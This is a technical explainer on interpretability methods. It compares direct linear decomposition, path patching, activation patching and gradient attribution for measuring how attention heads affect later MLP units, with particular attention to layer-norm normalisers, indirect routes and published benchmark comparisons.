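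In the worked example, w is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0). The part of w along the stream is (0.36, 0.48, 0, 0), and subtracting it from w leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0, 0). Dividing by 2.5 gives a gradient of (0.256, −0.192, 0, 0).

To score a component that wrote the vector cₖ, with zero as the baseline, we take the dot product of cₖ with this gradient:

score = (w · cₖ) / s − (p − b) × (cₖ · r) / |r|²

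The first term is the component's contribution with the normaliser frozen. The fraction at the end is its share of the stream's squared length. Here are both quantities for the worked example, along with the actual fall in the pre-activation when only the component's direct signal to the target is removed:

| Component | Contribution, frozen | Share of squared length | Gradient score, live | Actual fall, live |
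|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 24% | 0.512 | 0.715 |
| Unit M | 0.4 | 12% | 0.256 | 0.306 |
| Head B | 0 | 64% | −0.768 | −0.800 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 100% | 0 | 0.221 |

The contributions sum to p − b and the shares sum to one, so the gradient scores sum to almost exactly zero. This is true for any unit on any prompt, even in an untrained model. The small remainder comes from the constant ε. Ali and colleagues proved that it equals ε / (variance + ε) of the frozen total, which is less than 0.001% of that total in the example.

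Individual scores can still be accurate when they sum to zero. Head B's score of −0.768, for example, is close to its actual effect of −0.8. But the scores can't be read as shares of the unit's input, because a component scores above zero only if it turns the stream towards the unit's input weights. It scores zero if its share of the unit's input equals its share of the stream's squared length.

The zero sum also depends on using a zero baseline. If the baseline is instead the stream r′ from a contrasting prompt, the scores sum to −r′ · ∂p/∂r, which is usually not zero.

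Integrated gradients don't solve the problem if all components start from zero together. Along that path the stream grows without changing direction, so the pre-activation hardly changes except very close to the start, where ε matters. With ε at 0.00001, the integral gives 4.06 for head A, 2.03 for unit M and −4.89 for head B. These scores sum to 1.2, but making ε ten times smaller would raise A's score to 4.65. If only one head's signal varies and the others stay fixed, integrated gradients give that head its exact effect.

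### What a frozen normaliser hides

Head B's direct contribution to the target unit is zero, but removing B changes the stream from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the normaliser from 2.5 to 1.5. The unit's pre-activation then rises from 1.2 to its maximum of 2.0, and its activation rises from 1.062 to 1.954. Any method that freezes the normaliser misses this effect.

For the direct path from any head to an ungated unit, the effect of removal splits into two parts:

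fall in p = head's contribution − (s / s′ − 1) × contributions of everything else

where s′ is the normaliser without the head. For B, this is 0 − 0.667 × 1.2 = −0.8. For A, it is 0.8 − 0.213 × 0.4 = 0.715. The two methods agree if the normaliser stays the same, or if the other components' contributions cancel out.

Head A's value of 0.8 leaves out any change in the normaliser. The 0.715 is lower because the smaller normaliser increases M's contribution from 0.4 to 0.485. The 0.512 is the gradient estimate, which uses the initial slope throughout. The slope with respect to A's first coordinate actually rises from 0.256 to 0.457 as A's signal shrinks and the stream turns towards B's axis.

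Head A's effect also depends on whether B is present. Without B, A's frozen contribution is 2 / 1.5 = 1.333, but its actual effect is zero. Removing A's direct signal changes the stream from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the same direction, so the pre-activation stays at 2.0.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the final normaliser as roughly constant across heads at each prediction step, so it changes the size of their scores but not their order. This assumption is reasonable when each head barely affects the normaliser. It fails in the worked example, where B has the smallest frozen contribution but the largest actual effect.

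However, removing B affects every unit in the layer, because it multiplies the other components' contributions by 5/3. For units that don't read B's axis, such as the target, this moves the total further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. A unit that does read B's axis also loses B's direct contribution. Whether B "suppresses" the target unit depends on whether a change to the whole layer should count as suppression.

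### How much the normaliser matters in real models

The worked example exaggerates the problem because its stream has only four dimensions. Nanda argues that two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and that most of the stream has nothing to do with the circuit under study. A head output that is one-twentieth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it supplies 0.25 per cent of the stream's squared length. Removing that output lowers the normaliser by only about 0.13 per cent.

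Layer norm affects a patch of the whole residual stream differently, because much of the change can lie along the stream's own direction. Nanda expected gradient estimates for such patches to work almost perfectly near the final layer, where little computation remains, and was surprised that layer norm made them inaccurate. In the task of naming the right person, attribution patching approximated the effect of patching individual heads well, but not whole streams.

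Even for heads, a small change in the normaliser can matter if the head's contribution is also small. The corrections in the gradient formula and the contributions both sum to p − b, so their averages are equal. Freezing the normaliser is therefore safest for heads whose contributions are much larger than average.

#### Self-repair by the normaliser

A real head's output is not always at right angles to the rest of the stream. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied why removing a head often changes the model's output less than expected from the head's direct contribution. They replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and measured the change in the correct token's logit. If a head contributed 0.5 to this logit but replacing its output lowered the logit by only 0.2, they counted the remaining 0.3 as self-repair.

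The final normaliser did some of the repair, though they had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it. If several components push towards the same prediction, each one's output points partly in the direction of the residual stream. Removing one reduces the stream's norm, and dividing by the smaller normaliser amplifies what the others wrote. They tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The normaliser shrank in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99 per cent when they replaced it with the head's average, and 100 per cent when they replaced it with zero. For another head in that layer, replacing its output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. Only the normaliser could have caused this rise, because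 no attention or MLP layer came after the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normaliser's repair amounts to about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They call this figure directional rather than precise. To get it, they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, so tokens where the normaliser made the loss worse counted as zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

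When removing a head makes the normaliser smaller, the other components' contributions to an MLP unit are amplified, but the unit's bias doesn't change. If those contributions sum to a negative number, amplifying them lowers the pre-activation, which adds to the drop from removing a head that had pushed it up.

#### Models without layer norm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the effect of layer norm by removing it from GPT-2 models, from Small to XL. They replaced the number that layer norm divides by with a fixed value, its average over a batch of text, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. They removed one layer norm at a time because removing all of them at once ruined the model. On filtered text from the Pile, the final models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison models.

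They then compared each head's frozen contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The average discrepancy, as a share of the average actual effect, was 49 per cent in the original GPT-2 Small (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66), 58 per cent in a control model that they fine-tuned with layer norm in place, and zero in the model without layer norm.

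The zero follows from the algebra, since a fixed divisor makes the two calculations identical. The 49 per cent is more informative but may not apply to MLP units. It concerns the final layer norm and a token's logit, and the discrepancy grows with the total contribution of the other components, which may be quite different for a unit. Subtracting the whole output also means using a baseline of zero, which shrank the normaliser most consistently in Rushing and Nanda's test.

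Removing layer norm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream before each block on 480 prompts from the name task, and compared the gradient estimates with actual patching. The average improvement per layer over the fine-tuned control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no clear change. They conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of the error. This is surprising because layer norm should distort the estimates most when the whole stream is patched. But the experiment covered every route to the output, including later attention and MLP layers. The direct path from a head to a unit's pre-activation has no other nonlinearities, so layer norm must cause all of the gradient's error there.

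#### Units that work through the normaliser

Some components seem to work much as head B does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", MLP units in the last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on any token's logit. These units write mostly into directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. This increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final layer norm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction usually stays the same.

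Stolfo and colleagues set each unit's activation to its average, once with the final layer norm free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random units in GPT-2 Small, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, freezing the layer norm removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

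Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by replacing the activations of the three strongest such units with their averages. This increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without layer norm. That version was also more confident overall, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

These studies examine how units affect the output rather than how heads affect units. But an MLP unit is insensitive to many more directions than the output matrix is. In GPT-2 Small, each unit reads only one direction of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a head can easily write little along it. Such a head would have to contribute a sizeable part of the residual stream's norm to change the unit's input noticeably through layer norm's scaling alone.

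### Whether to freeze the normaliser

Nanda thinks treating the normaliser as a constant is principled if the model doesn't use it for computation, but "pretty broken" if it does. The entropy neurons show that models sometimes do use it this way. There are still good reasons to treat it as a constant.

When the normaliser is frozen, a head's score measures only what the head wrote along the direction the unit reads. The scores for different heads can then be added together, and they exclude changes that rescale the whole layer. Freezing also removes side effects of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing layer norm or replacing activations with something other than zero, to keep the model closer to its normal states.

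Freezing all normalisers at their original values helped Gong and colleagues identify the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small when the main name-copying heads are removed. They ranked heads by how much more important each became after the removal. A backup head ranked above another randomly chosen head 94.1 per cent of the time with live normalisers and 98.3 per cent with frozen ones. Freezing preserved about 80 per cent of the backup heads' increase in importance, while the average increase for other heads fell below zero. Most of the backup signal therefore came from the heads themselves, and the rescaling mainly added noise.

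Ali and colleagues tested freezing in the backward pass of classification models. They started from an empty input, added tokens or other input parts in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the right class. Freezing only the normaliser ranked these parts better than the ordinary gradient did on all nine datasets. On one film-review dataset, the area under the confidence curve rose from 0.847 to 0.907. Freezing the attention weights as well raised it only to 0.908.

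These results show that freezing can produce more useful rankings, but not that a frozen score predicts what a unit would do without a given head. A frozen normaliser can also create a state that never occurs in the model. After head B is removed, dividing the stream by the old normaliser gives the target unit an input with a root mean square of 0.6, but a live RMS norm would always give it an input with a root mean square of 1.

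In some experiments, the choice between live and frozen normalisers reverses the conclusion. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of deleting four large coordinates from the stream in models that combine two types of attention. In a model with 340 million parameters, the score on one benchmark, SWDE, fell from 30.5 to 2.3 per cent with live normalisers but only to 29.7 per cent with frozen ones, so almost all the damage came from rescaling the remaining coordinates. On a second benchmark, FDA, the score fell from 38.3 to 2.3 per cent with live normalisers and still fell to 7.0 per cent with frozen ones. In a larger model, the average score was lower with frozen normalisers (22.3 per cent) than with live ones (28.9 per cent).

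Other results are less sensitive to normalisation. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), the main effect was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2, and freezing the final normaliser changed neither sign.

For the direct path from a head to a unit, researchers can compute both the frozen and live values from the same stored vectors. The frozen value measures how much the head added to the unit's input, and the live value shows how that input would change without the head's signal. The difference between them is the normaliser's effect.

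### When the normaliser changes between prompts

The normaliser is most stable early in the model. In GPT-2 Small, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* could treat the normaliser before the first MLP layer as constant for a given position and current token.

The length of the residual stream varies much more with depth. In GPT-2 XL, this length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer through most of the model, which multiplies it by 3.7 over 30 layers. If two units 30 layers apart have the same dot product with a head's output, the head contributes 3.7 times as much to the earlier one. Raw dot products therefore exaggerate a head's effect on later units relative to earlier ones.

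The largest differences are between token positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few tokens in Llama and Qwen models acquire very large values in a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes these values, and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them. The layers in between usually contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to these coordinates. The affected token is usually the first one or a delimiter, according to work cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports values hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's residual stream jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but it did not jump in the version without layer norm.

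At these positions, ordinary heads have almost no direct effect on MLP units. If another component in the worked example wrote 1,000 to the third coordinate, the normaliser would be about 500, and head A's contribution would fall from 0.8 to 0.004. Gradients would shrink by a similar factor because they are also divided by the normaliser. Removing the component that wrote the 1,000 would raise the pre-activation from 0.006 to 1.2, even though that component's contribution with the normaliser frozen would be zero.

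Such tokens can also distort averages taken over many positions. If 99 tokens have a normaliser of 2.5 and one has 500, the average is about 7.5, three times the typical value. Baroni and colleagues left out first tokens and end-of-text markers when they set a target length for the stream during fine-tuning. It makes sense to leave them out when averaging heads' contributions to a unit, too.

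## What if the head acts through the layers in between?

A head's direct path to a unit is one route among many. In GPT-2 small, a head in block 10 has 676 routes to a unit in block 12, and each extra block between them multiplies that number by 13 × 2 = 26. A head in block 1 therefore has 26¹¹ routes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A signal can enter a later head through the values that the head copies, or through its queries or keys, which are the vectors it compares to set its attention weights. Counting these three ways separately raises the factor per block from 26 to 74.

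Researchers can measure a head's combined effect through all routes without listing them. Activation patching reruns the layers in between, so it includes every route. A backward pass multiplies slopes layer by layer, which adds up the effects of all the routes as if each were linear. Direct linear decomposition counts only the direct route, and path patching counts whichever routes the researcher leaves open.

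In the worked example, head A has two routes to the target unit, one direct and one through unit M:

| Method | Routes counted | Head A's effect on the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct linear decomposition | Direct | 0.8 |
| Path patching, M frozen | Direct | 0.715 |
| Activation patching | Both | 1.2 |
| Gradient, live normaliser | Both | 1.024 |
| Gradient, frozen normaliser | Both | 1.6 |

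The normaliser doesn't affect the full drop of 1.2, because removing A and M leaves nothing along the axis that the target reads.

The gradient is wrong because it doesn't account for M's threshold. M's slope in the original run is 1, so the gradient predicts that removing A's signal of 2 will lower M's output by 2, from 1 to −1. M's output stops at zero, so it falls by only 1. With a frozen normaliser, this error accounts for the whole overestimate of 0.4. With a live normaliser, the estimate is closer, but only because two errors partly cancel. The live gradient would give 0.768 for M's real fall of 1, which is too low, and the predicted fall below zero adds 0.256.

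Taking the gradient in the run without A doesn't help. M is off in that run, so its slope is zero and the gradient omits the route through M. The resulting estimate is that adding A will raise the pre-activation by 1.0.

### Dividing the effect among the routes

The separate effects of the two routes don't add up to the total. Removing only A's direct signal lowers the pre-activation by 0.715. Keeping the direct signal and letting only M respond lowers it by 0.306. These sum to 1.021, not the total of 1.2, because each removal also changes the normaliser. The effect through M is therefore 0.306 when measured alone, but 1.2 − 0.715 = 0.485 when calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total. With a frozen normaliser, both calculations give 0.4.

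Even then, adding total effects counts some of the signal twice. Removing A lowers the pre-activation by 1.2 and removing M lowers it by 0.4, but M's 0.4 is part of A's 1.2, so their sum of 1.6 exceeds the unit's pre-activation of 1.2. Each figure still correctly predicts what happens when only that component is removed.

Blocking the gradient at other MLP layers prevents this double counting among MLP units. Yao and colleagues blocked it when ranking units in Pythia-1B by their effect on the choice between "is" and "are". They acknowledge that this underrates units whose contributions depend on later MLP layers, and that neither blocking the gradient nor leaving it unblocked is clearly unbiased. When they repeated the ranking with the gradient unblocked, 42 of the top 50 units were the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 were, so the choice mainly affected the weaker units. These scores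 measure each unit's effect on the prediction, so the overlap may differ for scores that measure heads' effects on units.

Chen and colleagues avoid double counting by moving credit instead of copying it. They pass each component's direct contribution back to whatever that component reads, until all of it reaches the input tokens. In the worked example, M's 0.4 would go back to A, the only component that M reads, giving A a total of 1.2. They can compute the total credit for each input token exactly. But to list individual routes, they have to drop any credit smaller than 0.001, so a signal spread over thousands of weak routes could disappear from the list.

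Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, add up the routes with matrix algebra. Their attribution graphs connect transcoder features, and the attention heads are part of the connections. If W is the matrix of connection strengths, W² contains the strengths of all two-step routes and W³ those of all three-step routes, so the influence over all routes is

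W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

The influence score adds up routes after making all strengths non-negative and scaling the inputs to each feature to sum to one. In tests that removed features from the model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this score. That is good evidence that adding up routes is useful for ranking. But because the strengths have no signs, the sum can't show that two routes cancel.

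### Routes that cancel

Suppose a head raises a unit's pre-activation by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a layer in between, for a total effect of 1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent would estimate the total as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Patching gives the correct total, but the total alone doesn't show the two large, opposing effects.

Kramár and colleagues identified this as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their improved version, AtP*, includes a correction called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute scores. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives a score of 10. In a 12-layer model, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives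 0.1. Kramár and colleagues divide by one less than the number of layers to compensate for the zero, so the final score is (10 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1.0. This matches the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant to keep such a component from being overlooked, and taking absolute values removes the sign of its effect.

They tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about which country a city is in. It greatly improved the ranking of three MLP units that ordinary attribution patching had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect on the prediction was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. This fits the cancellation explanation, since a direct effect can be that much larger than the total only if other routes cancel most of it. The third unit had no direct effect, so any cancellation there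 must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half that if researchers reuse intermediate results. It helps less when they average over many prompt pairs, because routes that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For MLP units, Kramár and colleagues recommend it only for studying a single pair.

### Later components that compensate or erase

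A later head may also contribute only when an earlier one is removed. Suppose a head adds 2 to a unit's pre-activation, and a backup head would add 1.5 if the first head were removed. The first head's contribution is 2, but removing it lowers the pre-activation by only 0.5. A gradient may give nearly 2, because it measures the response to a tiny change, which may be too small to trigger the backup head.

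The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example of this repair, and the normaliser can add to it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, shows signs of the same behaviour. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed the attention of selected heads in that model. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise begin attending when earlier ones stop, but left a closer study for future work.

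Erasure happens even when nobody intervenes. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They followed the output h of one first-layer head through the stream r with the ratio

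(r · h) / |h|²

which is 1 if the stream contains the whole output and 0 if it contains none. Across 300 text samples, the median stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 in the third attention layer. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 per cent of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from what the six heads copied, the ratio stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to the first head.

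Suppose the first head contributes 2 to the input of a unit in the third MLP layer. The six erasing heads then contribute about −1.8, leaving a net input of 0.2. Direct linear decomposition gives both contributions correctly, but someone who looked only at the first head would think its effect was ten times as large as it is. Path patching with the other heads frozen has the same problem. It removes the 2 but keeps the −1.8 that was cancelling it, so the unit's input falls by 2. If the erasing heads can respond to the change, the input falls by only about 0.2.

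Janiak and colleagues tested the effect on predictions rather than on MLP units. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But its score hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the preference could not have come from the sentence. The same replacement had a large effect on the other heads with the highest scores. Comparing the head's contribution with its contribution on another prompt, instead of with zero, would therefore have exposed the problem without patching. This evidence comes from one head in a small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is.

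### Heads that change where later heads look

Freezing attention weights hides another indirect effect, an earlier head's influence on where a later head attends. Suppose a later head attends to "Mary" with weight 0.9 and to "John" with weight 0.1. At full attention, what it copies from "Mary" would add 5 to a unit's pre-activation, and what it copies from "John" would add nothing, so the head contributes 4.5. An earlier head caused this preference by writing a signal that the later head uses in its query. Without that signal, both weights would be 0.5, and the later head would contribute 2.5. The earlier head therefore adds 2.0 to the unit's pre-activation, but with frozen attention weights its score is zero, unless it also writes something that the unit reads.

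This kind of influence is central to the task of naming the right person. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes how "inhibition heads" in GPT-2 Medium steer name-copying heads away from the repeated name. The paper also tested the mechanism on questions about the colours of objects, which the model answered correctly 49.6 per cent of the time. Adjusting four attention heads to behave as they do in the naming task raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent and changed the later copying heads as expected from the mechanism.

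#### When attention is saturated

The ordinary gradient passes through the attention weights, but it fails when they are saturated. If only one token's attention score varies, the weight on that token is a logistic sigmoid of its score minus a constant set by the other scores. When this difference is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Lowering the difference to −2 reduces the weight by 0.878, but the gradient predicts a reduction of only 0.020.

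This is the second failure that Kramár and colleagues correct in AtP*. To score a query, they combine the query from the contrasting prompt with the keys from the original prompt and calculate the new attention weights exactly. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. They score keys similarly. Scoring all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two forward runs. On the city prompts, this correction accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement in ranking the parts of attention heads.

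The correction applies when one replaces a query or key directly. If one replaces an earlier head's output, the gradient still passes through every later head's saturated softmax (the function that turns scores into weights). Kramár and colleagues discuss extending the correction to individual connections, which would cover the step from an earlier head to a later head's query.

AtP* can still miss important components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the results from subsets that include it with the results from those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effects that AtP* may have missed.

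#### Explaining the attention weights

The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* treat attention weights as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the heads attended to "Sally".

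Four months later, Kamath and colleagues added the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the stream at the position that attends, x_k is the stream at the position it attends to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Each stream is a sum of features, so the score is a sum with one term for every pair of features. A hundred features at each position give 10,000 pairs, which one can sort by size. For "Sally", the largest terms showed the heads looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names.

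They also wanted to know how much each head contributed to each connection between features. The number of chains of heads grows exponentially with depth, so they described the stream at every layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Each connection then spans only one layer and can't pass through two heads in a row. However, the step through an MLP layer is no longer linear, so the attributions for that step may hold only for the prompt under study.

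The method explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of the other words, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The method also produces separate lists of what a later head carried and why it attended where it did. Neither list gives a single number for how much an earlier head affected an MLP unit by redirecting the later one. Researchers could get that number by replacing the earlier head's signal only in the later head's query and measuring the unit's activation.

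Chen and colleagues produce a single number without patching, by dividing a later head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values. The equal split is a convention, but the query, key and value labels are informative. When they traced back from the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the heads that inhibit the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the queries and appeared in every trace. Among the inputs to the keys, the same heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48 per cent of traces. Path patching had found the same division between queries and keys. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which uses a single forward run to find the components and signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

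Freezing attention also limits what one can conclude about units in late layers. *ADAG* measures how much each input token contributes to a unit by multiplying the token's embedding by a RelP gradient that can't pass through queries or keys. Its finding that later units depend on more distant text therefore reflects the information heads copied, but not the words that determined where they attended. *ADAG* also excludes the beginning-of-text marker in every experiment. This makes the results easier to interpret, since many heads attend heavily to the first token, but the published shares cover only the remaining tokens and don't show how much of a late unit's total attribution went to the marker.

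### One head and 18 units in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues traced a complete route from MLP units through a head to other MLP units. They used sentences like "The guard near the doctors", where the next verb should agree with "guard". Each sentence had a counterpart with the subject's number switched ("The guards near the doctors"). They measured the agreement gap G, the average log probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus that of the form that fits its counterpart. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their counterparts.

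They then used two measures of a component's importance:

necessity = (G − G with the component at its average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the component's value from the counterpart) / (G − G on the counterpart)

Head 7 in layer 13 (counting from zero) had a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent on its own. Adding 18 MLP units raised necessity to 78 per cent and sufficiency to 83 per cent. Replacing the head together with all the units in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many units, raised them only to 83 and 88 per cent.

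Ten of the 18 units are at the subject's position in layers 1 to 12 and mainly detect plural nouns. The head carries their signal to the final position, where it can affect the other eight units, which are in layers 14 and 15. Three of these promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. Replacing the activations of all five opposing units with their averages increased the agreement gap by 24.7 per cent.

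The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73 per cent and a sufficiency of 82 per cent. But when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 per cent. Yao and colleagues chose some units by hand and removed three candidates that made little difference, so another selection might work as well. They don't claim the circuit is complete. Head 2 in layer 15, for example, carries some of the same information.

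Two formulas express how Yao and colleagues linked units to heads. For a unit n before the head h, they blocked the head:

effect through h = Suff(n) − Suff(n, with h blocked)

Suff(n) is the sufficiency of n alone, and blocking h means holding what it copies from n's position at its original value. For a unit after the head, they restored the unit:

effect through n = Suff(h) − Suff(h, with n restored)

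This method replaces the head's output and then restores n to its original activation. In the worked example, restoring M after removing A reduces A's effect on the target from 1.2 to 0.715, so the method would assign 0.485 to the route through M.

In models saved early in training, these measurements showed that most of the important units worked through head 7 in layer 15. As head 7 in layer 13 became more important later in training, many of the same units began to work through it instead, although the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. The head that activates a given unit or receives a signal from it can therefore change without a visible change in behaviour.

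Restoring a unit measures how much of the head's effect on the prediction passes through that unit, not how strongly the head drives the unit. If a head changes a unit's activation from 0 to 5 but the unit's output doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are", the result is zero. The result can be negative for a unit that makes the correct verb less likely, because restoring that unit increases the effect of replacing the head.

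Yao and colleagues report how the units respond to the subject. For example, unit 1160 in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 when the subject is plural and −0.06 when it is singular. But they don't report how much of that difference disappears when they replace only the head's output. For the four circuit units in layer 14, the stored vectors from two runs are enough to calculate this exactly. Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so nothing lies between a head in layer 13 and a unit in layer 14 at the same position, and the head's total effect on these units equals its direct effect.

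## Which methods match actual interventions in published tests?

The comparisons below test how closely gradient methods reproduce real interventions, and some of the results carry over to pairs of a head and a later MLP unit. Most of the comparisons score single components, and those that score connections don't pair heads with individual units. They also judge the scores by the model's output instead of a unit's activation, and they leave out direct linear decomposition. An ideal test would score many pairs of a head and a later MLP unit with direct linear decomposition, path patching and gradients, then compare the scores with the change in the unit's activation when researchers replace the head's output and rerun the model.

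### Gradient estimates for single heads

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the right person, predicting a later year and completing a fact. The contrasting prompt swapped the names in the first task and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two. The researchers measured the outcome as the log probability of the correct next token.

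Their main measure is the average error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −1 to 3 and the five estimates are off by 0.4 on average, the error is 10 per cent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
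| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

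The corrections add the second-order term to the gradient estimate, either once or at each of five steps between the original output and its replacement. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG, which moves everything together. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for each method in the last two columns. The two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction was slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on Llama because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

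In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error on the name task. Swapping the names changed the heads' outputs so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicted the rest of the path. Splitting the change into three or more steps fixed this.

The errors that remain after five steps are harder to explain. With enough steps, both integrated gradients for a single head and the multi-step correction should converge to the exact patching effect. On the fact tasks, the two methods agreed to within about half a percentage point, which suggests that both had nearly converged, but both missed the patching results by 32 to 64 per cent. On the Pythia-410M name task, integrated gradients still had an error of 18.47 per cent with 35 steps. Too few steps probably can't explain these errors. The estimates and the reference may have measured slightly different things,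 but Zhang and Wang don't identify a mismatch. The high errors on the fact tasks are therefore weak evidence that gradients work badly on such tasks.

Attribution patching often ranked heads well even when its estimates of their effects were inaccurate. On the GPT-2 name task, its top 20 heads included all of the true top 20 except head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated tokens. That head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

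Zhang and Wang propose the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign, and recommend checking components where it is above 0.3. For this head it was 1.32. In a test on 3,600 heads and units in Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

No baseline consistently made gradient estimates more accurate. In GPT-2, the median error for heads on the name task was 13.2 per cent with a zero baseline and 4.9 per cent with a baseline from another prompt. In Pythia-410M, the zero baseline gave the smaller error, 9.4 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent.

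### Patching a unit before or after its activation function

Zhang and Wang also patched individual MLP units, some before the activation function and some after it. The outcome was again the model's output. These are median errors over all the sampled components and prompts:

| Component | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 72% |
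| Units before GELU, GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63% |
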